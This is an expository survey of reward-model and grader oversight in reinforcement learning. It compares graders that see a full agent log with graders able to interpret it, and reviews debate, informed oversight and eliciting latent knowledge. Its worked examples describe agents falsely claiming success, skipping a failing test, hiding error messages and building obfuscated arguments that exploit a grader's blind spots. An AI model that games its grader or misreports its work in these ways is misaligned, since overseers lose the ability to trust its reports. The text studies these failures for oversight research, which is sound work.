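# Information parity versus capability parity between a policy and its grader

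## What a grader sees and what it can work out

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can score tasks that have checkable answers. Many tasks don't have them, so developers often use another language model to score the attempts, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model being trained is the policy, or the agent when it acts with tools over many steps. The grader, which many papers call the judge, is the model or person whose scores determine the policy's reward.

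The grader is often a weaker model than the policy. It also often sees less, which is a separate handicap. Information parity means that the grader sees the policy's whole trajectory, including its instructions, observations, tool calls, tool outputs and final message. Capability parity means that the grader can draw any conclusion from that evidence that the policy can. A developer can usually provide information parity by giving the grader a longer log. It is harder to settle whether that is enough to keep the policy's reports honest, or whether the grader must also understand the log as well as the policy does.

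### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the simplest schemes, the grader answers yes or no and the reward is 1 or 0. A single verdict is noisy, so some developers average several. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their grader eight times on every solution to a mathematics problem. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, it earned 0.75.

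The training algorithm then compares rewards. Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, the policy produces several responses to the same query, and each counts as good or bad relative to the others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight in which six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The mean is 0.675, so training makes the six responses more likely and the other two less likely. If all eight had the same score, the policy would learn nothing from the group. Truth affects this calculation only through the grader's scores, so training treats a false report that scores 0.8 the same as a true one with that score.

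Cost is one reason to use a weak grader. Even the small experiment in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, needed 64 verdicts per training step over 150 to 250 steps, or roughly 10,000 to 16,000 verdicts per run. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe that developers often use strong proprietary models to check answers, and they question whether the expense is always worthwhile.

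The other reason is the order in which models are developed. When a laboratory trains its best model yet, the available graders are earlier models, and Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for development to proceed with the previous generation as grader. They imitated this by using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to grade a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The policy was slightly worse than the grader at solving the problems at first, but it soon overtook the grader because training improved the policy while the grader stayed fixed. A grader that starts out as capable as the policy can therefore be less capable by the end of training.

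### A coding agent reports a fixed bug

Suppose a payment service occasionally charges a customer twice. A coding agent is asked to fix this. It edits the code and reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass, but the bug is still there.

In case one the grader reads only this final message. It has nothing to check the claim against, and a more capable grader would have the same problem. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures this with a simulated customer-support desk. It inserts single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's reply unchanged. A grader with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs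 from correct ones.

In case two the grader reads the whole log. One line shows that the agent marked the test for double charges as "skip" before it ran the test suite, so "all tests pass" covers only the other tests. A grader needs some skill, though not much, to see this. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter grader, shown every step and instructed to check each one, flagged all the faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs. An 8-billion-parameter grader from another model family, given the same view and instruction, flagged every clean run too, so it could not use the evidence it had.

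In case three the log is complete and the agent skipped nothing. The new code takes a lock, looks for an earlier payment and writes the new one, but it releases the lock a moment before the database commits the write. A second request that arrives in that gap finds no earlier payment and charges the customer again. The test passes because it sends its requests one after another and never hits the gap. The log contains everything needed to find the error, and the agent can work it out, but the grader cannot follow the timing argument and accepts the fix. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark for concurrent code, describes such bugs as notoriously difficult to anticipate and diagnose even for experienced developers.

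Real failures can easily be misclassified as case three. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) concludes that reasoning was not the main bottleneck for its agent. The codebase had about 406,000 lines, so the agent had to choose what to read, and only the state of the running system recorded the order in which operations had interleaved. The paper also cites evidence that frontier models reliably find races and deadlocks when they can see all of a small program. A grader that misses a concurrency bug may lack the relevant trace rather than the ability to reason about it, and only an experiment that supplies the trace can distinguish these explanations.

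False claims of success are fairly common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured the share of failures in which agents claimed to have completed the task. It was 3% in one customer-service domain, 45–48% in others, and 75.8% among coding-agent runs that ended with an explicit statement of status.

### Where the two parities come apart

In debate, two models argue against each other before a grader. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three debate regimes in an appendix. In the capability-asymmetric regime, the debaters are stronger models than the grader, for example GPT-4-Turbo debaters before a GPT-3.5-Turbo grader, and the natural baseline is the grader's performance alone. In the information-asymmetric regime, all parties may be the same model, but the grader cannot read the text that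 the question is about. The baseline there is consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer. In the symmetric regime, debaters and grader have equal capability and information, and the baseline is that same model answering alone.

The table sets these regimes against the two parities and the coding agent.

| | Grader interprets the evidence as well as the policy | Grader interprets it less well |
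|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the whole trajectory | Symmetric. The log shows the skipped test and the grader understands what that means. | Capability asymmetric. The log is complete, but the grader cannot follow the locking error. |
| Grader sees only part of it | Information asymmetric. An able grader reads the final message and nothing else. | Both gaps at once. A weak grader reads the final message, and would miss the locking error in the full log too. |

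The bottom right cell has no name in the appendix, though it is probably common in practice. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a method that trains the agent to collect visual evidence of its own success, so that a lightweight grader can look at a few snapshots instead of a long and noisy trajectory. This may well make the grader's job easier, but it also lets the agent choose the evidence it is graded on.

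Khan and colleagues used hidden text in their experiments as a stand-in for a difference in ability, and they acknowledge that future models may outdo their supervisors in ways other than knowing more. Hidden text is convenient because an experimenter can control exactly what is hidden but cannot adjust a model's understanding as precisely. The stand-in is imperfect, though, because quoting the right lines can help a grader that lacks a passage, but not one that already has those lines and cannot follow an argument about locks.

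Capability parity, as defined here, depends on the evidence at hand, not on the size of the models. A small grader may match a large agent on a skipped test but fall far behind it on the locking error. Parity also does not guarantee a correct verdict. If neither the agent nor the grader can follow the locking error, they have parity, but the agent's report is an honest mistake and the grader still rewards it.

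### What a false report pays

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how both gaps reach the policy. Suppose the fix has failed. A claim of success earns R if the grader accepts it and nothing otherwise. Let f be the grader's false positive rate, meaning the share of such false claims that it accepts. The claim then earns f × R on average. An admission of failure earns a fixed partial credit h. Honesty pays better only if

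h > f × R.

With R = 1 and h = 0.2, f has to stay below 0.2. If the grader accepts one false claim in four, a false report earns an average reward of 0.25 and a true one earns 0.2, so training will gradually favour the false report even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

Raising h works only up to a limit. When the fix has worked, a claim of success earns t × R, where t is the share of true claims that the grader accepts. If h exceeds that amount, the agent does best by reporting failure every time. A reward that favours the true report in both situations therefore needs f × R < h < t × R, which is possible only if f is smaller than t. A grader that reads only the final message cannot meet this condition when the message is the same after success and after failure, because it accepts both equally often. Then f equals t, and no value of h works. A grader that has the full log but cannot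 follow the locking error gives the agent nearly the same incentive to claim success falsely. It cannot tell a fix with the error from a fix without it, so f rises towards t for bugs of this kind.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports an actual training run with this structure. The models answered short factual questions and received 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". One grader, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Answering therefore averaged a reward of 0.7 to 0.8, against 0.5 for abstaining, and the models learned to answer everything. Llama-3.1-8B trained with this grader gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, against 11 when an answer key set the reward. Training with the answer key could also fail when h was generous. On one dataset, four of six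 runs of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

The value of f also depends on the policy being graded. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with the same grader and the same kind of evidence. Weak models tended to make surface errors such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong ones carried an early mistake through a consistent argument. A partial credit that was high enough for a weak policy can therefore be much too low for a stronger successor.

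Wrong rejections also do harm, but less than wrong acceptances. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a grader that accepts a wrong answer trains the policy to reason badly, whereas one that rejects a right answer only leaves good work unrewarded. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves a version of this for a yes-or-no grader that picks one answer from many samples. False positives limit how often the chosen answer is right, however many samples there are, while false negatives only slow the approach to the maximum. If half of all samples are correct and the grader accepts every correct one along with a fifth of the wrong ones, the chosen answer is right five times in six, and more sampling will not raise that rate.

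### Measuring a grader's ability

Researchers mean different things when they call a grader "weaker". Parameter count is the easiest measure to report and probably the least informative. In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, two graders of almost the same size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, initially accepted 16% and 28% of a small policy's wrong answers when their thresholds were each set to accept 80% of the right ones.

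A model's benchmark score or solve rate, the share of problems it gets right on its own, is closer to what people usually mean by capability. Kenton and colleagues used this measure to confirm that their grader was weaker than the policy. The grader solved about 66% of the problems, and the policy soon passed that level. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the same idea to define asymmetry. Each party's accuracy when answering alone rises with its capability, and there is an asymmetry if the grader is less capable than the better of two consultants.

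A grader's usefulness for reward, however, depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other studies report the Matthews correlation coefficient or macro-F1, both of which penalise a grader that gives nearly everything the same verdict. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, no combination of grader and prompt exceeded an AUC of 0.65 on false claims of success in customer-service tasks.

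A model can be better at grading answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists some reasons: recognising a name is easier than recalling it, a verdict is a choice between two words while an answer is a long sequence that can go wrong at any step, and for many computational problems checking a solution takes less work than finding one. The models tested by Elasky and colleagues solved 60–74% of their coding and logic problems and judged 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. Those ranges exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would get half of all verdicts right but solve almost no programming problems.

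A grader can also miss an error in work it could have done itself. Wang shows a Qwen2.5-7B grader accepting a solution that is correct until the last step, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Accepting that sum doesn't show that the model can't add. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared answering with judging across 11 models and 21 tasks. Models that answered better generally judged better too. But whether a model answered a particular question correctly was only weakly related to whether it judged an answer to that question correctly, once the correctness of the judged answer was held constant. Much of the trouble was leniency. Averaged over the tasks, each of the 11 graders overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points.

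Zhou and colleagues found a closer connection, but it depended on the problem's difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, grading accuracy rose almost linearly with solve rate. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 0.65, whatever the grader's ability. Graders often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were grading, which helps only when their own answer is right. When graders rejected correct solutions to hard problems, their own working contained a mistake in 39% of cases.

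## Theory: when complete evidence is enough for a limited grader

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, coined the term "informed oversight" for the problem of rewarding an agent that knows something about its own action that the overseer does not. Even an overseer smarter than the agent can reward the wrong thing. Suppose an agent is supposed to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needed only one picture to make the copy, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying.

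If the log shows which picture the agent opened, the overseer needs little skill to spot the copy. Information parity is enough here because the relevant fact appears in the run. It is not enough if the agent memorised the picture during earlier training and so never opened it in the run, or if the overseer cannot read the log. In another of Christiano's examples, the agent defends a computer system and the overseer sees every bit that crosses an interface. Those bits include any attack, but an overseer who cannot interpret them learns almost nothing and can miss the attack even when the log has no gaps.

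### What the overseer would have to know

Arbital's *Informed oversight* (2016) states the condition under which the reward works. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and let the reward be the overseer's estimate of U(y). From the agent's position, maximising this reward is equivalent to maximising U if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict the direction of the overseer's errors. The overseer may make many errors and still meet this condition. Errors that the agent can foresee are dangerous because it can choose outputs that cause them.

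Two of Arbital's examples show how a smarter overseer can fail. In the first, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, the overseer's will probably differ from the agent's, and it cannot tell whether the agent's part belongs to a complete solution. The second uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of fixed length and cannot be reversed by any known method. The agent must produce a string that is not the hash of any short text beginning with 111. A random string will do, but if the agent secretly hashes such a text instead, the result looks just as random.

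A comment below the entry points out that the Sudoku agent can justify its answer by revealing the rest of the solution, and the overseer can easily reward it for doing so. In the hash example, an honest agent has nothing to reveal, because no short proof shows that a string is innocent. The hashed text would be a short proof of guilt, but a guilty agent has no reason to reveal it.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define an overseer that would never be at such a disadvantage. He was particularly interested in the different inferences that two reasoners draw from the same data, the gap that remains once the log is complete. Under his definition, the overseer's beliefs dominate the policy's if an observer who learns both would always side with the overseer. For example, if the overseer gives a fix a 20% chance of being sound and the policy's behaviour implies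 90%, an observer who hears both numbers should settle on 20%. The overseer has to pass this test for every belief that one could reasonably read into the policy's computation, including those the policy never states. If the policy designs a computer with a working backdoor, such an overseer knows about the backdoor.

This is a demanding form of capability parity, and Christiano does not prove that any practical overseer achieves it. A policy that reasons by explicit deduction is easier to match, because the overseer can follow each step and use past data to check the starting assumptions. Christiano worries more about heuristics that training selects because they predict well, with no supporting argument that a person could follow. To match these, the overseer may also need the training data, and must work out what the heuristic implies about the case at hand. For example, a coding agent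 may judge that a piece of locking code looks wrong based on a very large number of training examples. The log of one run contains none of those examples, so a grader can have the whole trajectory and still lack the experience behind the policy's judgement.

### What the log contains and what a grader can use

Information theory sets a firm limit on grading from an incomplete log. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be whether the fix works, X the full log, and t(X) whatever part or summary of the log reaches the grader. The data-processing inequality states that

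I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The same reasoning applies to the next step, from what the grader reads to its verdict. If the final message is the same after success and failure, it carries zero bits about Y, and so does any verdict based on it alone.

The inequality assumes only that the verdict depends on Y solely through what the grader reads. This holds for a grader that reads a log and answers, but not for one that can run the tests itself, because running them gives it new evidence. Giving a grader tools therefore changes its information and perhaps also its ability.

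The inequality gives no assurance in the other direction. A full log may contain a whole bit about Y without a given grader being able to extract any of it, since Shannon's definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that observer with a class V of predictors, such as all those that run within some time limit. A predictor f reads x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each outcome y. Its loss is −log f[x](y), which is large when it gave a low probability to what happened. They define

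H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V achieves given X,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees no evidence. The second quantity is the usable information.

For example, suppose half of all fixes work. Without evidence, the best prediction is 50%, and the expected loss is 1 bit. Suppose the best predictor in V, given the log, always assigns 90% probability to one outcome and is right 90% of the time. Its expected loss is about 0.47 bits, so the log holds about 0.53 bits of usable information for predictors in V. If V contained every possible function, the usable information would equal Shannon's mutual information.

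Computation can create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The encrypted and decrypted messages have the same mutual information with any prediction target, because unlimited computation can convert one into the other. But a language-processing model can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text and a good deal from the decrypted text.

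Their theory also requires that V include predictors that ignore the evidence, a condition they call optional ignorance. This condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, so evidence cannot hurt the best predictor in V. Real graders, perhaps including the smaller one in Mohammadi's experiment, may be unable to ignore a log that confuses them. Usable information also measures how much the evidence helps the best predictor in V, but a training run uses one particular grader, which may do much worse.

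### A product of two primes

A constructed case shows how far the two measures can diverge. An agent must create an encryption key from two random 1,024-bit primes, p and q, and its instructions require the middle binary digit of the smaller prime to be 1. The log records only their product, N. Let Y be whether the agent met the requirement. Random primes meet it about half the time, so uncertainty about Y starts at about 1 bit.

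N has only one prime factorisation, so it determines the smaller prime and therefore the digit. An unlimited grader would factor N and have no uncertainty left, so the log contains the full bit. But nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer, or to obtain the digit without factoring. If V consists of graders that run in a practical amount of time, the best of them can do little better than guess. If the log also includes p and q, a grader with modest arithmetic can confirm that both are prime, check that their product is N and read off the digit.

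| What the log shows | Shannon information about Y | Usable information for a practical grader |
|---|---|---|
| "The key meets the requirement", written in every case | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The product N | 1 bit | almost 0 bits |
| The product N and both primes | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The primes add no information in Shannon's sense because they are a function of N, but the practical grader needs them to determine the digit rather than guess it. The agent cannot cheat by supplying false factors, since they would fail the multiplication or the primality test. The grader cannot check a bare statement that the digit is 1 in this way, so the statement is useful only as long as such statements are usually true. Training against the grader may make them less reliable.

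The agent chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy and takes no skill at factoring, whereas the grader has to factor N. Xu and colleagues observe that usable information is asymmetric in this way for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. A grader identical to the policy would fail here, and so would a much stronger one. The log with only N was complete by Shannon's measure, but it fell short of information parity because it left out the two primes. Information parity is the more useful test here because it counts intermediate results as evidence even when a powerful enough reader could recompute them.

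Few agent logs contain a factoring problem, and no theorem shows that a locking error is hard to find, so usable information in ordinary logs has to be measured. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from a sample if the predictor class is not too complex, but their bound still requires many labelled runs. Suppose that no predictor ever gives an outcome less than about 5% probability, and a developer has 10,000 logs with known outcomes. At 90% confidence, one of the bound's two error terms alone is about 0.15 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for a full bit. The guarantee also assumes that the logs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and therefore the distribution, so a measurement made before training may not describe later logs.

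### Rewarding what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about what a policy learns from an evaluator who sees too little. In the paper's model, the policy sees the full state of its environment, while a human sees only observations of it. The human forms a belief about what happened and compares two runs by their expected value under that belief. The training algorithm treats these comparisons as if they came from someone who saw everything. If the comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, training favours the policy whose runs look best to the human.

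Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages by sending them to a file that discards them. To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −2, a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −3 because nobody will repair it, and leaving the system untouched is worth 0. When no error appears, the human thinks it 90% likely that the assistant did nothing and 10% likely that it hid a failure. The human therefore values an empty log at −0.3, higher than the −2 for a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. Hiding would lose its advantage only if the human thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely.

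Their theorem compares the policy that looks best with the one that is truly best. If the first actually performs worse, it must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes the human overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would. In overjustification, it reduces the human's underestimation but performs worse as a result. In a second software example, the assistant makes a good impression with overly verbose logs, but these clutter its output.

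Full observation removes both faults under a strong assumption about the human evaluator, called Boltzmann rationality. The human is assumed to prefer the better run with a probability that rises with the true difference in value, and so makes random errors but always judges by the correct values. If the human also sees every state, these probabilities reveal the differences in value between runs. The differences determine each run's value up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic and acknowledge that it is false in practice.

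The mathematics also covers a grader that sees everything but misreads it. Lang and colleagues recover full observation by making two functions the identity. One maps states to observations, and the other maps observations to the grader's beliefs. A complete log makes only the first function the identity. If the grader sees the locking error but believes the fix is sound, the belief function is still wrong. The theorem allows any belief function, so its conclusion still applies. Whenever the policy that looks best to the grader is worse than the truly best policy, it will either inflate its results or spend effort on appearances.

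Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit agent logs fairly well. A fixed rule for selecting parts of the log makes observations deterministic, and a frozen grader model has more stable beliefs than a human. But Lang and colleagues exclude cases where observations depend directly on the agent's actions, as when an AI that manages someone's assets reports gains it has not made. A coding agent writes its own final message, so it has a way to mislead that the theorem does not cover. The theorem also describes the policy that perfect optimisation with unlimited data would reach, and a short training run may stop well before that point.

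Lang and colleagues then suppose that the developer knows the human's belief function and corrects for it. The feedback then determines each run's value up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. For example, suppose two runs produce the same observation and the human always considers them equally likely. The developer can learn only their average value from the feedback, so raising one run's value by 100 and lowering the other's by 100 would leave the feedback unchanged. Other observations resolve the ambiguity in some environments, but in others it remains large enough that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad.

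### Beliefs about a log in full view

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explicitly separates the two gaps. A human may lack access to the full trajectory, or may have it and be unable to compute the features that matter. The paper's example of the second gap is a proof attempt, which a reader can see in full without being able to judge whether it is correct. In the paper's notation, λ is the features a trajectory has and ε is the features the human believes it has, and the two can differ even when the human observes everything.

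One proposal is to model the evaluator's mistaken beliefs and treat the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. For example, in an older robot-control experiment, evaluators watched a simulated hand on video and sometimes approved because it appeared to hold a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows what the evaluators believed, their approval is good evidence that holding the ball is desirable, and training can then reward actual grasps.

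Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the true value of every trajectory if the belief model is complete. The model is complete, for instance, if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. Since nobody can write down a person's features exactly, they also prove that a broader model can stand in for the true one if it is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a foundation model.

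In the coding agent example, the developer already knows that a working fix is good and a double charge is bad, but doesn't know λ for this particular log, meaning whether the lock opens too early. The theory assumes that λ is known, so the method doesn't solve the developer's problem. Anything that can reliably compute λ already has the ability the grader lacks. The method is more promising when the evaluator's values are uncertain than when the evaluator's competence is uncertain.

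In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore whether a grader could get the missing facts from the policy itself. In their example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and the owner checks the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model of the vault may represent the theft even though the video looks normal, so the owner would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

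The owner could train a second network, the reporter, to answer such questions from the AI's internal state, using cases where people know the right answer. An honest reporter, which translates what the AI knows, would fit these cases, but so would one that works out what a human would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every training case where the human is right, so the training data cannot favour the honest one. Their answers differ when the picture is in front of the lens. More cameras would rule out some tricks, but the ambiguity would remain for the rest. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described extracting latent knowledge as an unsolved problem.

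In the vault example, the grader lacks both an observation and an inference, whereas with a complete coding log it lacks only the inference. If the agent worked out that the lock opens too early, that conclusion may exist in its internal state without appearing in its messages. A reliable reporter would give the grader that conclusion directly, but it would have nothing to extract if the agent never noticed the error.

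### When checking is cheaper than finding

A limited grader can still do well if it only has to check a proof. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Finding the proof, such as a completed Sudoku or the two prime factors of a number, may take far longer than checking it.

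The locking error also has one, a sequence of events in which request B looks for an earlier payment before the database has committed request A's. A grader that could never have found this sequence may be able to follow it, and a program could replay it. The search is much larger than the check, because two requests of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and one damaging order is enough to refute the claim that the bug is fixed.

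A claim of success is harder to support than to refute, because it requires that no order of events leads to a double charge, and one harmless example does not establish that. Some programs make the proof easy. If the code holds the lock from the first check until the database has committed, that single observation covers every order of events, and even a weak grader may be able to confirm it. An agent could learn to write such code if the grader rewarded only fixes it can verify.

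Rejecting whatever the grader cannot follow is also a natural response to the informed oversight problem. It prevents some false claims from earning a reward, but Christiano emphasised a drawback in his exchanges about the problem. Many useful actions work for reasons that are hard to explain, and a developer who refuses to reward them ends up with a less useful agent than one who accepts the risk. But rewarding results that merely appear good brings back the original problem.

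### What an opponent can add

An agent has little reason to reveal the sequence that refutes its own claim, so a debate gives that task to an opponent. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) analysed how far this extends what a limited judge can settle. A polynomial-time judge hearing one side's argument can settle questions in NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

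The gain comes from narrowing the dispute. One debater makes a claim, the other attacks a particular part of it, the first defends that part, and so on until they disagree about something the judge can check unaided. In the payment case, the opponent presents the sequence that charges twice. The agent must name the step it disputes, for example B's failure to see A's payment, and the grader only has to check how the database treats uncommitted writes. The judge reads only one path through the full tree of possible arguments, which may be enormous.

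If the grader already has the whole log and the debaters reason only from that log, their arguments add no Shannon information, so everything they contribute is usable information. If the grader sees only the final message, a debater who quotes the log also supplies missing evidence. An experiment that hides the log from the grader therefore measures the combined effect of new evidence and usable information.

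The 2018 result assumes optimal play, which could require exponential computation from the honest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) weakens this assumption with protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover systems whose behaviour involves chance. They require the disputed computation to have polynomial length and break down into steps, and human judgement to be available at the few points in the debate where it is needed.

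An agent log meets part of this condition, because it is a sequence of steps and a judge can check whether a command produced a particular output. But the log records what the agent did, not a step-by-step derivation of the claim that the fix is correct. If the agent wrote the code from trained intuition, there may be no such derivation for the debaters to argue over.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

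Barnes and Christiano (2020) raised a further objection, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing which step is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so it knows the argument contains an error, but it cannot locate it. Suppose the dishonest debater divides all the possible orders of events into 1,000 groups and claims that each group is harmless. The honest debater has seen duplicate charges in the accounts but does not know which group produced them. If it must choose one group to challenge, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

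The judge has no good rule for this situation. Accepting every argument in which the opponent cannot locate an error rewards obfuscation. Rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed would also rule out honest ones, since the judge cannot tell honest objections from dishonest ones. More evidence may not help, because the judge may already have the complete log and the complete argument. A judge as capable as the debaters would be no better off, because they cannot locate the error either.

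Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. It can give each of the 1,000 groups a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and if it treats them as independent, the chance that all are harmless is about 37%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will find it hard to show that any single estimate is wrong.

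Under this protocol, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's, but only if it has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. The argument about 1,000 groups is unstable because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover who relied on it would face the same doubt as a dishonest one. Security and concurrency claims often have this form, since a single exception defeats them. The argument that the lock stays closed until the commit is more likely to be stable because it depends on far fewer parts. The theorem assumes that agents have stable arguments for their true reports, but whether they usually do is an open empirical question.

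### How many true labels a grader can replace

With all of these methods, a developer still needs to know how often the grader is wrong. The direct approach is to obtain true labels for a sample of runs, through expert review or thorough testing, and compare them with the grader's verdicts. Because true labels are expensive, a developer might collect only a few, use them to estimate the grader's bias, and rely on a large number of corrected verdicts for the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the required number of true labels by more than half.

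Suppose a policy gets 80 of every 100 answers right, and the grader misjudges 20 of every 100. At best, the grader rejects all 20 wrong answers along with 20 right ones. Then the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.375. With a standard statistical correction, an unlimited supply of such verdicts reduces the number of true labels needed to estimate the policy's accuracy by 37.5%. If the policy's and the grader's error rates stay equal as they shrink, the reduction approaches 50% but never exceeds it.

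The bound applies to estimating an average on a fixed distribution. It does not limit how well a grader can judge an individual log, and it stops applying when the grader's verdicts are right more often than the policy's answers. Better evidence can help a grader become that accurate, for example by showing it the skipped test. But a fixed grader may lose this advantage as the policy improves, and each change in the policy also makes the earlier labels less representative of the runs the grader now has to judge.

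## Experiments that change what the grader is shown

An experimenter can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of ability by keeping the grader fixed and changing only what it is shown. Any improvement then comes from the added material. Repeating the comparison with stronger graders tests whether ability can make up for missing material.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used public datasets whose errors people or programs had already marked. Their graders read each output with or without the material it had to be consistent with, such as retrieved passages, a news article or an instruction. In one example, a homeowner's question was how much a second storey typically costs to build. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader that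 read only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, but it flagged the reply when it could also read the passages.

### A stronger grader or the missing source

The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with Opus costing 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash. Each grader judged whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, once without seeing the document and once with it. Kumar and colleagues scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a grader flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Seeing the document raised scores by about 0.2, while the choice of grader changed them by about 0.02 in either condition.

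In a harder test, the same graders had to locate the wrong passages in 300 answers, 250 of which contained errors. Their score was F1, which is high only if a grader finds most of the errors and most of what it flags is wrong. The most capable grader scored 0.217 without the source, and a mid-tier grader scored 0.336 with it. Without the source, the graders flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors.

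In both tests, more capable graders did not make up for missing evidence, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. But two of the three graders came from the same price tier, and Kumar and colleagues caution that similar scores over such a narrow range do not establish a limit for all models. They also tried to strengthen a grader without giving it the source, by adding a program that looked for contradictions within the answer. The share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers contradicted the source but not themselves.

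When graders were shown the source, their ability hardly mattered on the 1,100 claims but mattered more on the harder test. On that test, F1 with the source ranged from 0.336 to 0.476, a wider gap than the one between the best grader without the source and the worst grader with it.

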